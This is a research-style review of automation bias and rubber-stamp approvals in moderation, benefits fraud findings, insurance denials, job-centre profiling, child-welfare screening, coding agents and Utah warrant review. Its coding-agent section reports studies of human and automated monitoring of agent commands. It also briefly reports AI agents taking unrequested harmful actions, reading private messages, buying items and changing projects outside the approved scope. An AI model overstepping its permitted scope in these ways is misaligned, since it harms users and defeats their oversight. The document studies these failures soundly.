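The best evidence here on how people decide after seeing software's answer comes from a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data. Comparisons between people and software do not test this. Participants saw suggestions presented as coming from an AI, some of them wrong. They were less likely to correct the wrong ones if a correction took extra effort or if they had a more favourable view of AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the experiment as an example of automation bias.

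The result on effort matters especially for moderation because platforms design the screens moderators use. If agreeing with a label takes one click and rejecting it means choosing a replacement from a menu, the design encourages moderators to agree. Facebook's process may do the opposite in some cases, since a moderator who confirms a violation has to record which policy was violated. Filling in that policy automatically would save time but would also remove a small obstacle to agreeing. The participants were not working moderators under pressure to meet a quota, so the size of the effect could be quite different on a platform.

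*Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling* (2021) tested a tool that shows people the five labels an AI ranks as most likely and lets them open the full list if none fits. The study used a more accurate and a less accurate AI to look for over-reliance. A shortlist speeds up the work when it contains the right label. Otherwise, the person has to notice that the label is missing and open the full list, and this kind of extra effort discouraged corrections in the larger experiment.

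In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), moderators decide in advance when to trust the model. For example, they might let it act only on comments containing certain words. This way, they make a few considered decisions instead of thousands of quick approvals. But a badly chosen rule could repeat the same mistake thousands of times, so someone would still have to check samples of the results.

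Moderators do not approve every request for removal. People reviewed all the notices of allegedly illegal content that Facebook users submitted under the Digital Services Act in the first half of 2025, and about 19% of roughly 654,000 notices led to a removal or restriction. The rate was 79% for notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations that national regulators have recognised for this purpose, or 43% including 339 notices that Meta could not assign to either Facebook or Instagram. Moderators may trust these organisations more, but the organisations probably also submit better notices, so the higher rate is not evidence that moderators defer to them.

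### Long shifts and high volumes

There is very little direct evidence on whether moderators make more mistakes late in a shift or when they review more posts. The platforms' public reports do not break accuracy down by hour or by the number of items each person reviews. The annotation experiment varied how much effort a correction took, not the length of a shift or the size of a queue.

The effect of recent staff cuts on mistakes is also unclear. Meta employees described "skeleton teams", some with half or two-thirds of their former staff, and said that mistakes were getting harder to fix. But the company was giving more decisions to AI at the same time, so a rise in mistakes could come from the software, from overloaded people or from both.

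Platforms could fairly easily test how shifts and workloads affect moderators' decisions, because they already audit samples of those decisions. They would only need to record the time of each decision and assign posts at random across shifts and workloads.

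## Officials and insurers approving automated benefit decisions

People who lose an unemployment benefit or a medical payment often don't appeal, so the agency or insurer that stopped the money may never learn which of its decisions were wrong. Michigan's unemployment agency is an exception, because in 2016 and 2017 it reviewed more than 60,000 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. A computer had made some of these findings alone, and investigators had handled others, so the results allow a rough comparison of software with and without a human reviewer.

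### How MiDAS inferred fraud

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to search for discrepancies between what people on benefits had told the agency and what employers reported. The software could take a case from the first flag to the seizure of a tax refund without anyone's involvement. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed logic trees, fixed sequences of if-then rules that the agency controlled.

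One source of false flags was income spreading, which the same court described in an earlier ruling, *Opinion and Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions*. Eligibility for benefits depends on what a person earned that week, but MiDAS took their income for the whole quarter and divided it evenly among the weeks. Suppose someone earns $1,300 a week for five weeks, loses the job, and truthfully reports no earnings for the remaining eight weeks of the quarter. MiDAS would assign $500 to each of the 13 weeks and treat the last eight as weeks of unreported wages. One plaintiff, who blames income spreading for her case, received a notice listing earnings of $733.45 in every week from early April to late June. The agency demanded $4,706 for those weeks and added a penalty of four times that amount.

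Fraud requires intent, which a discrepancy alone does not prove. MiDAS had no means of assessing intent, so its findings of intent depended on a multiple-choice questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to reply online or 14 days by post, and missing the deadline counted as deliberately misleading the agency. Certain answers also led to a finding of fraud, even if the claimant indicated that any false information was unintentional. Some questionnaires concerned benefits that had ended a year or more earlier, and went to old addresses or online accounts that people no longer checked.

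Staff could also decide these cases, but they used the same logic trees, which required a finding of fraud if a claimant had not replied.

The agency's records make it hard to tell whether a person or the software made a decision. In one plaintiff's case, an agency witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings. But the records label the decisive steps "batch", which means that the software took them, and those steps took several seconds and happened between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. An employee had opened the cases, but the software had decided them. An institution can therefore believe that a person reviewed a case when that person only opened it.

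CSG, a consulting firm that advised the agency, had proposed a different design in which MiDAS would recommend a decision and an examiner would review it. If the examiner disagreed with the software, the case would go to a manager for approval. Disagreeing would therefore have taken longer than agreeing, and in the labelling experiment people corrected fewer wrong suggestions when corrections took extra effort. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the penalty was too harsh on claimants, though that reluctance might have been a useful safeguard.

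The agency's director switched off the automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. The following month, the U.S. Department of Labor told her that an automated system may not make a finding of fraud.

### What the re-reviews found

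The agency announced the results of its re-reviews in stages.

| Announced | Who made the original finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| May 2017 (interim) | Computer flag, some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| August 2017 | Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| August 2017 | Computer flag, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

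The last two rows show the most complete results, which the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The agency reversed 43,928 findings in total, or 70%, according to the Small Business Association of Michigan.

The better-known figure of 93% comes from the first round of reviews. *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (Michigan Building Trades, 2017) reports that the state had reviewed 22,427 of 53,633 flagged cases and cleared 20,965. The computer had decided these cases alone, according to the Associated Press (2017). The 85% figure from August covers nearly twice as many computer-only findings. If it includes the first round, the agency must have reversed about 74% of the computer-only findings it reviewed later, and the two figures are compatible.

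That explanation is likely but not certain, because the agency's categories shifted. In May it counted a little over 20,000 findings by computer alone and about 28,000 with some staff involvement. In August it counted many more computer-only findings and fewer with staff involvement. It may have reclassified cases that an employee had only opened as computer-only, but it gave no reason. Either way, 93% is not the error rate for everyone the agency accused, although later accounts such as Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* give it as the rate for the whole system.

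The agency later withdrew 44% of the findings that involved an investigator, so the human step left many bad findings in place. The error rate was roughly half that of findings made without an investigator, but this comparison cannot show how many mistakes the investigators prevented.

The referred cases were not a random sample. They may have been more doubtful than the others, or may have had stronger evidence of fraud. They had also involved contact with the claimant, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), and a claimant who hears about an accusation can answer it.

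The re-review also covered only people who had received a fraud penalty. It left out cases where an investigator looked at a flag and dropped it, so the published figures don't measure how many wrong flags investigators stopped. If 85% of the flags they received were wrong, the same rate as among those the computer decided alone, investigators who upheld every sound flag would have had to stop about 86% of the wrong ones to end up with findings that were 44% wrong. If only 44% of the flags they received were wrong, they could have approved every flag and ended up with the same error rate.

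The reasons for the reversals make it even harder to blame the investigators. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) lists them for the staff-involved cases the agency had finished by May. In 72% of the reversals, the original finding had relied on averaging wages over a quarter, a method the US Department of Labor later disallowed. Without those cases, the reversal rate would have been about 13% instead of 47.5%. Another 22.5% of the reversals rested on information that reached the agency only after the original decision. The absence of an overpayment was the reason for just 5% of the reversals.

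An investigator who accepted averaged wages was following agency policy and may not have been deferring to the software. Reading the same file more carefully under the same rules would probably have prevented few of these mistakes, while phoning the employer for weekly figures or tracking down the claimant might have prevented many more. The Michigan figures are therefore weak evidence of automation bias, but good evidence that reviewers cannot be relied on to catch an error built into their own instructions.

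A reversal did not always mean the claimant had been entitled to the money. In August the agency said that most of the people concerned had received benefits they should not have, but had not intended fraud. It also reversed findings based on averaged wages when the employer did not supply a weekly breakdown, as often happened, so some of those claimants may have been overpaid too. The false findings of intent were still serious mistakes, because a finding of intent added a penalty of up to four times the debt.

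The agency had little financial reason to look for these mistakes. Michigan Public reported in *State review* that the fund that received penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. The agency later set out to refund $20.8 million, and Michigan passed a law against basing a fraud finding only on a computer-identified discrepancy. A federal appeals court ruled for the agency's supervisors because the plaintiffs had not shown a violation of clearly established law, according to Justia's summary of *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). In a separate case, a state court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024.

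### Cigna's batch denials

At Cigna, a large American health insurer, a doctor did sign every denial. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023 the investigative news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported how Cigna's doctors handled these reviews for a large class of routine claims.

Cigna lists the tests and treatments it accepts for each illness, and its PxDx software (short for procedure-to-diagnosis) flags claims that don't match the list. Former employees said the company's doctors, known as medical directors, then signed the denials in batches without opening the patient's file. One said it took ten seconds to sign 50. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

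One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in those two months. At 1.2 seconds each, that is about 40 hours of work. Even if she had worked full-time on nothing else, she would have had less than ten seconds per claim, too little for any doctor to open and read a medical record. Her trust in the software and her tiredness therefore hardly matter here. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said that requiring doctors to review each claim manually would have meant hiring many more of them. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared these cases.

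Cigna disputes much of this account. It told ProPublica that the report was "biased and incomplete", that PxDx exists to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it never prevents care because the review happens after treatment. Cigna (2025) denied in court that PxDx is an "algorithm". Its fullest reply is in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a filing in a lawsuit by patients. There Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a denial.

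If Cigna is right, some of these reviews could be quick without being careless. Checking that a diagnosis code is missing from a list takes little time, and the software will seldom get it wrong. But a doctor is there to notice when the list does not suit the patient, and that usually requires more information than two codes. ProPublica's main example was a patient, himself a physician, whose doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay for the $350 blood test, which confirmed the deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

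Neither ProPublica nor Cigna has published an error rate for the denials, and one case is not enough to estimate it. Appeals would not reveal the rate either, because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. The bills were small enough that many patients would pay them. When they did, a mistaken denial saved Cigna money, so the company, like the Michigan agency, had little financial reason to find its own errors. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it estimated that the change would add more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million.

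The patients' lawsuit has tested whether a doctor's signature counts as a decision. Their insurance plans said a medical director would determine medical necessity, and Cigna argued that it had complied because doctors used the system. In March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). It held that the plan's wording plainly rules out leaving the decision to an algorithm while a doctor merely "pushes the button".

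In that ruling, the judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, and he has not yet decided what Cigna's doctors did. He dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment. He also found that Cigna had not used PxDx on three of the six plaintiffs, which removed them from the remaining claims. The case was still at the evidence stage in August 2026, when the two sides proposed in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) a deadline of 29 October for the patients to apply to sue on behalf of a wider group. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

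California fined Cigna $500,000 for denying claims as "not medically necessary" without a physician exercising clinical judgment, according to *12 payers recently fined by states* in Becker's Payer Issues. This closely resembles the complaint about PxDx, though the fine may concern other denials.

### Polish job centres

From 2014, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. A clerk asked each person standard questions and entered the answers, and software calculated a profile that the clerk could then change. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland*, a 2015 study by Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that clerks changed the profile in only 0.58% of cases.

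The software relied on a short questionnaire, so it is unlikely to have been accurate enough to need so few changes. If 5% of the profiles were wrong, the clerks corrected at most 12% of the mistakes.

The clerks' reasons are less clear. Accounts of the system mention a lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors, and a belief that the computer was objective. Only the last is automation bias in the ordinary sense. The recorded changes may also understate how much the clerks influenced the results. A clerk who thought someone belonged in another profile could ask a question differently or record a borderline answer more generously, so that the software produced the desired profile and no override was needed. Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of the legal basis for it.

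### Call screeners who resisted wrong scores

The best evidence that officials can catch a machine's mistakes in real work comes from child welfare in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone phones to report possible abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. Since 2016, the screener has seen a score from 1 to 20 that software calculates from county records. For the highest scores, the default is to investigate, and a screener who disagrees needs a supervisor's approval.

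For a time, a technical fault caused the software to display some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova calculated the correct scores and compared them with what the screeners had seen and done. The screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

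This evidence is valuable because the errors were real, nobody had warned the screeners about them, and the decisions affected actual families. It also shows that requiring a supervisor's involvement, as CSG proposed in Michigan, does not always stop people from disagreeing with the software. The screeners' decisions had changed after the county introduced the software, so they were not just ignoring it.

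The Allegheny screeners may never have noticed that anything was wrong with the scores. A screener who considers both the score and the caller's account will tend to depart from wrong scores more often, because the other evidence will not support them. This is a good result for the family even if the screener never suspects the machine, but the screener needs other evidence. These screeners had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's history, whereas Cigna's doctors reportedly signed without opening the file. The study measured errors against the score the software should have displayed, so it cannot show whether the screeners' decisions were right for the children.

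Later work in the same county supports the same conclusion. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022), compared four years of screeners' decisions with what the software alone would have recommended. The gap between the shares of Black and white children referred for investigation was 9% with the screeners and would have been 20% with the software alone. Some judges also depart often from the risk scores they receive, but the results are not always as good.

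### Experiments with civil servants

Field cases like these rarely separate the effect of trust in a machine from the effects of workload and agency policy, but experiments can. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, published in 2023, reports three experiments that Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction and other information that gave them reason to doubt it, then made a decision about public employees. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

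Participants in three experiments were no more likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the expert. The first experiment had 605 members of the public, the second had 904 people, and the third had 1,345 civil servants. The experiments therefore provided no evidence of automation bias.

These experiments, though, tested only whether people follow advice more often when it comes from an algorithm than when it comes from an expert. Someone who follows doubtful advice from both equally often shows no automation bias by this measure, but that person would still approve the machine's mistakes when working through an approval queue. Each participant also made only a few decisions, so the results have little bearing on what happens after the software has been right several hundred times in a row.

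The second experiment also tested selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants did this, and it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show the pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that they may have been unusually alert to discrimination because the experiment took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud and used a risk model that produced discriminatory results. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it, and civil servants may simply be less prone to the bias than the public.

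Selective adherence would be a serious problem in a benefits office even if officials were generally sceptical of software. They would question its mistakes about people they sympathised with but approve those about people they already suspected. Their overall rate of disagreement with the software could seem acceptable while one group had almost no protection from its mistakes.

In a larger 2025 experiment, reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their review did little to correct the unfair system. Deciding who gets a loan is similar to deciding who gets a benefit, though the participants were not officials.

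The contrast with Allegheny County is probably due to the kind of error. A wrong score for one family can clash with what the screener has just heard on the phone. Discrimination may be visible only when someone compares many decisions, because each rejected applicant has some weakness that could justify the decision. Staff warnings led Michigan to switch off automatic fraud findings. The staff had told their director that the system was finding fraud too often, which they could have learned only by seeing many claimants' files.

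## Software developers approving an AI agent's commands

Benefits agencies and social media platforms seldom know which of the recommendations their reviewers approved were bad, so they cannot tell whether reviewers catch fewer mistakes as approvals accumulate. A large experiment measured this in software testers supervising a coding agent, a language-model program that carries out programming tasks mostly on its own.

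### How a coding agent asks permission

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why a website's login page stopped working. The agent reads the code, edits files and runs commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. One command might run a harmless test, and the next might delete a folder or send data to another machine.

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, in manual mode the program stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, and waits for the developer to allow or refuse the action. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* also describes a "Yes, and don't ask again" option.

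Approving a command is riskier than accepting code, which the developer can still read and discard later. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, point out that a command can delete data, and opening a file can expose secrets, without leaving a trace in the finished code.

Developers may answer dozens or hundreds of approval requests a day. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users have at some point switched the requests off or chosen not to be asked again about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests off.

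### One dangerous command per session

The same announcement reports a study of 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text had been changed, so approving the request did no harm.

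The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The breakdown below follows from Anthropic's totals.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught about 15% of the commands that the automated check blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands that the check missed seem to have been harder for people to recognise too. That is discouraging for anyone who plans to have a person review what an automated filter lets through, including a court that screens requests before a judge sees them.

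The catch rate also fell as sessions went on. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more requests.

This evidence about high-volume review is unusually direct because the researchers knew which command was bad and could count every approval of it as a miss. They could also compare the misses with the number of requests each tester had already answered.

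### Why the catch rate fell

Anthropic does not report whether it randomised the position of the dangerous command, so the decline may have another explanation. Testers who clicked through requests quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 requests before the dangerous one appeared. If so, the late group would have contained more careless people from the start. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study compares different people and cannot show whether any one person became less careful.

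The automated check did equally well at every session length, which is evidence against another possible explanation, that the late commands were harder to spot.

Chance is a less likely explanation. Anthropic does not give the size of the late group, but the overall catch rate implies that it included at most about 30% of the testers, so the 5% figure may be based on 15 or fewer refusals. Even so, a drop from 17% to 5% would be surprising by chance unless the late group was very small.

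If answering many requests did make testers less careful, a run of 50 safe commands may have taught them to stop checking, as steady reliability did in the 1993 flight simulation. They may instead have been tired, but Anthropic counted requests, not hours. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving some testers a rest after 50 requests. A rest should help if testers are tired, but it would not change what they have learned about the requests.

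The number of requests a tester had already reviewed also explains only a small part of the failure. If all the testers had kept catching 17% of dangerous commands, as they did early on, they would have stopped about 179 instead of 143 and still approved about 874. Some may have formed habits in previous work with coding agents, so their early requests in this study were not necessarily among the first they had ever reviewed. Still, shorter sessions alone would probably not have made these testers good reviewers.

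### Would developers do better on their own projects?

The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. Someone who knows an environment exists only for a study may reasonably not care if a command wipes it. Developers who could lose a week's work would probably read the commands more carefully.

But some features of the study should have made the dangerous command easier to catch. People often take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. The dangerous command also replaced an ordinary request, so it may have had little to do with the task. A real agent's mistake can look like a sensible next step, such as deleting old files after a request to tidy up.

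Anthropic used a model to grade sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Having something at stake evidently did not prevent every mistaken approval, though some of the harmful actions may have run under a standing permission, without anyone reading a request.

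Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish an unflattering result about human review, because it used the study to justify making automated review the default for most subscribers. It did not report how often the testers refused safe commands, and it did not tell any group to review every command carefully. The study therefore measures what people do when nobody has asked them to be vigilant, and careful reviewers might do much better. Anthropic had acknowledged in an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, that automated review is not a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

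In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's announcement, the independent developer Willison (2026) agreed that constant approval requests do not make people safe. He also noted that the automated check would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

### What independent studies found

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 113 people who did not work in software supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, including reading private messages and buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

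The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. They spent about eight seconds on each decision. Their catch rate was more than four times that of Anthropic's testers, although most of the unrequested actions were far less alarming than a clearly dangerous command.

The most likely reasons are that bad actions made up 39% of the queue and the whole task took a few minutes. The actions also appeared in plain language, with details such as the amount of money or the recipient. These participants had nothing real at stake either, so a lack of consequences alone cannot explain a catch rate as low as 13.6%.

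Yan also tested ways of reducing the number of requests. In one group, software handled eight harmless actions and left participants with ten decisions, seven of them about unrequested actions. They blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, no better than people who decided about all 18 actions. Another group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Their options were "allow", "ask" and "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the software asked them about an unrequested action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the people who decided about all 18 actions.

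Those two percentages are not strictly comparable, because participants' own rules determined which actions they saw. But neither group with fewer requests reviewed them more strictly. The sessions were too short to show what effect fewer requests would have over a working day.

Surveys suggest that careless approval is also common among people who use coding agents at work. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, so careful code review did not reliably extend to commands.

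Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents did not review actions more closely either. Of these developers, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. Hearing about problems probably does not make people careless, but it clearly did not lead this group to review closely. Similarly, an experimenter's demand for accountability had no significant effect on professional pilots. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving six of seven types of action less carefully than others did.

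Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 20.6% approved by default, and 33.6% had become less careful over time. One interviewee said they "stopped caring" because the agent was "asking for similar permissions", and others blamed deadlines.

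These habits are self-reported, and people may overstate how careful they are. About three-quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, but a person who approves requests without reading them will not notice which ones are of those kinds.

Salerno and colleagues also warn against software that learns from past approvals, because a developer who repeatedly clicks "allow" may be tired or in a hurry, and the software would then make a permanent rule from approvals given without attention.

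### Single commands and whole plans

A coding agent can present a plan before it starts work. Claude Code's users reject 39% of these plans but approve 97% of requests for permission to take a single action. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people click without thinking, but the rate alone cannot establish this.

The 39% figure also doesn't measure how often people catch harmful plans, because people often reject harmless plans when they want something different. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in when an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while 34% mentioned risky or destructive commands. People who ask for plans may also be unusually careful.

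The contrast makes it hard to argue that users defer to the agent about everything. When users review a plan, they judge it against what they want, which they know well. Judging a command can require technical knowledge and an understanding of what the agent has done so far, and the request interrupts the developer's other work. Developers also supervise agents in ways that approval rates don't measure. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes oversight that starts when developers configure the agent and plan the work, and continues as they check the results.

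People can miss many defects even when they review only a few large pieces of work, which suggests that the size of the item isn't what matters. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of review with 36 programmers in *Looks Fine to Me*. Each programmer used an agent to complete six small programming tasks, two of which contained a defect that the supplied tests did not reveal. Participants found and fixed 27.8% of these defects in the first three tasks, and 51.4% in the next three, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. Every participant received this feedback, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

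Some tasks also contained an obvious failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a visible mistake makes people more alert only briefly. Participants also gave high confidence ratings to 79% of the solutions in which they had missed the defect.

People can be just as compliant about larger decisions. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 analysts evaluate a policy with a coding agent. For each of four analytical choices, the agent favoured one of two defensible options, selected by coin flip. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Neither option was wrong, so the analysts were not missing errors. But they had only a few important decisions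 to make, so a long queue cannot explain why they followed the agent so often.

What the reviewer can judge from an item therefore seems to matter more than its size or the number of items. Developers are likely to notice when a plan does not match their goal, but may miss a subtle defect in a finished program. The survey by Wu and colleagues offers some support. Developers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in the code, were less likely to approve four types of sensitive action without close review. But this may simply be because careful people both inspect diffs and review sensitive actions closely. None of these studies ran a proper test, which would place the same dangerous step in a plan for some reviewers and in a separate request for others, while keeping the number of decisions equal.

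An agent can also depart from a plan after someone approves it. Salerno and colleagues interviewed one person who gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, and the agent changed others too. An institution that asks people to approve plans would still need a way to stop actions the plan did not cover.

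## Judges approving electronic search warrants in Utah

Judges who review search warrants work much like developers who approve an agent's commands. Someone else proposes an action, often while the judge is busy with other work, and the judge nearly always approves it. Utah's electronic system records when a judge opens each application and when the judge decides. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) used those records to study 33,465 applications that about 120 judges reviewed between March 2017 and January 2020.

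The study shows how judges handle a steady supply of requests that are probably mostly sound, but it cannot show whether they defer to machines, because the applicants were police officers.

### How a judge reviews a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires probable cause for a warrant, meaning enough facts for a reasonable person to believe that someone has committed a crime and that the search will find evidence of it. The warrant must also describe specifically what the police may search and seize. Courts have declined to express probable cause as a percentage, and judges disagree about how much certainty it requires. In a 1982 survey of 166 judges, answers averaged about 45% and ranged from 10% to 90%.

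If a 45% chance of finding evidence is enough for probable cause, many proper searches will find nothing, so a fruitless search does not show that the judge was wrong to allow it. A bad recommendation here is an application whose facts don't establish probable cause or don't justify the full scope of the search requested.

Judges review warrants ex parte, meaning without hearing from the suspect, because a suspect who knew about a search could hide the evidence. The judge usually has only the officer's affidavit, a written statement made under oath, which limits what even a careful judge can catch. The judge who approved the warrant for Breonna Taylor's home in Louisville, where police shot and killed her in 2020, reportedly signed five no-knock warrants in twelve minutes. According to de Figueiredo and colleagues, the affidavit contained little or no evidence to justify entering without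 knocking, which a careful judge could have noticed. But investigators found that officers had also lied under oath, and a judge who reads only the officer's account may have no way to detect a lie.

In Utah, an officer applies for an electronic search warrant by choosing a template and filling in fields about their own experience, the facts of the case, and what they want to search. Training slides from UCJIS (2025), the state's criminal justice information system, show that a green tick appears when the officer has completed the required fields, so the tick doesn't indicate whether the facts are sufficient for a warrant.

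The system then alerts the on-call judge by text message, email or pager, at any hour. Review time runs from when the judge opens the application to when the judge decides. The judge can approve the application by submitting a warrant that the system has already mostly filled in, but has to give a reason to deny it.

Each of Utah's eight judicial districts typically has one judge on call at a time, for a shift of a week to a month. That judge also handles arrest warrants, protective orders and early bail decisions. Utah judges informally call the shift "Signing Week".

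### Quick approvals and slower denials

Half of all reviews took 3 minutes 3 seconds or less. Judges decided 3,684 applications, or 11%, within a minute.

| Outcome | Applications | Fastest tenth took at most | Median time | Mean time without extreme outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 0:57 | 2:50 | 6:47 |
| Denied | 2,195 | 2:33 | 6:54 | 20:51 |
| Withdrawn by the officer | 1,453 | 0:30 | 6:32 | 38:04 |
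| All | 33,465 | 0:57 | 3:03 | 9:03 |

Judges approved 93% of applications at first submission and 98% eventually, excluding applications that officers withdrew. With withdrawals included, the rates were 90% and 97%.

About 70% of the applications that failed at first later succeeded, so a denial in Utah usually leads to a second attempt. Some officers will have added missing facts or narrowed the search before trying again, so the 98% figure is a poor measure of how closely judges read applications. Judges can also change a warrant's wording before they approve it, but the study does not report how often they did. The federal court that oversees intelligence surveillance does publish how often it modifies applications.

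Judges took more than twice as long to deny applications as to approve them. De Figueiredo and colleagues find this at odds with the theory of judicial review, since a judge must confirm every element to approve an application but needs only one missing element to deny it. But a judge can be sure that something is missing only after reading to the end. Doubtful applications also take longer to think about, and the judge has to write a reason for refusing. The researchers suggest that judges expect to approve, so they finish quickly if everything looks normal. This is plausible, and it resembles how radiologists search when they expect a scan to be clear.

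A high approval rate may also mean that officers send judges few weak applications. Officers want their warrants approved, and they learn what judges will accept. If the prospect of review stops an officer from submitting a weak application, the review has worked even though no denial appears in the records.

### Innocent explanations for the speed

Judges and lawyers who saw early results suggested several reasons why a quick review might still be proper. The researchers tested four of these reasons, mostly by removing the applications each one covered and recalculating the median.

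| Approvals included | Median time |
|---|---|
| All | 2:50 |
| Without drink-driving warrants | 3:11 |
| Without affidavits nearly identical to another | 2:39 |
| First submissions only | 2:53 |

The type of crime explains a little of how quickly judges approve warrants. Requests to test a suspected drunk driver's blood follow a formula, and the evidence disappears as the body breaks down the alcohol. Judges approved these requests in a median of 1 minute 58 seconds, but excluding them raised the overall median by only 21 seconds. That increase may be too low, because some drunk-driving warrants may have remained in the slower group. The study's counts suggest that the researchers' software could not identify the crime in about half of the approvals. But even warrants that the software linked only to violent crime had a median of 3 minutes 17 seconds.

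Near-identical affidavits are a more plausible explanation for the short review times. Judge Todd Shaughnessy told The Salt Lake Tribune that officers sometimes submit as many as 70 affidavits for one crime scene, with only a sentence or two changed, and that he skips to the new information. To test this explanation, the researchers compared the wording of all approved affidavits and removed those that closely matched another. The median review time fell slightly, but it should have risen if Shaughnessy's explanation were correct.

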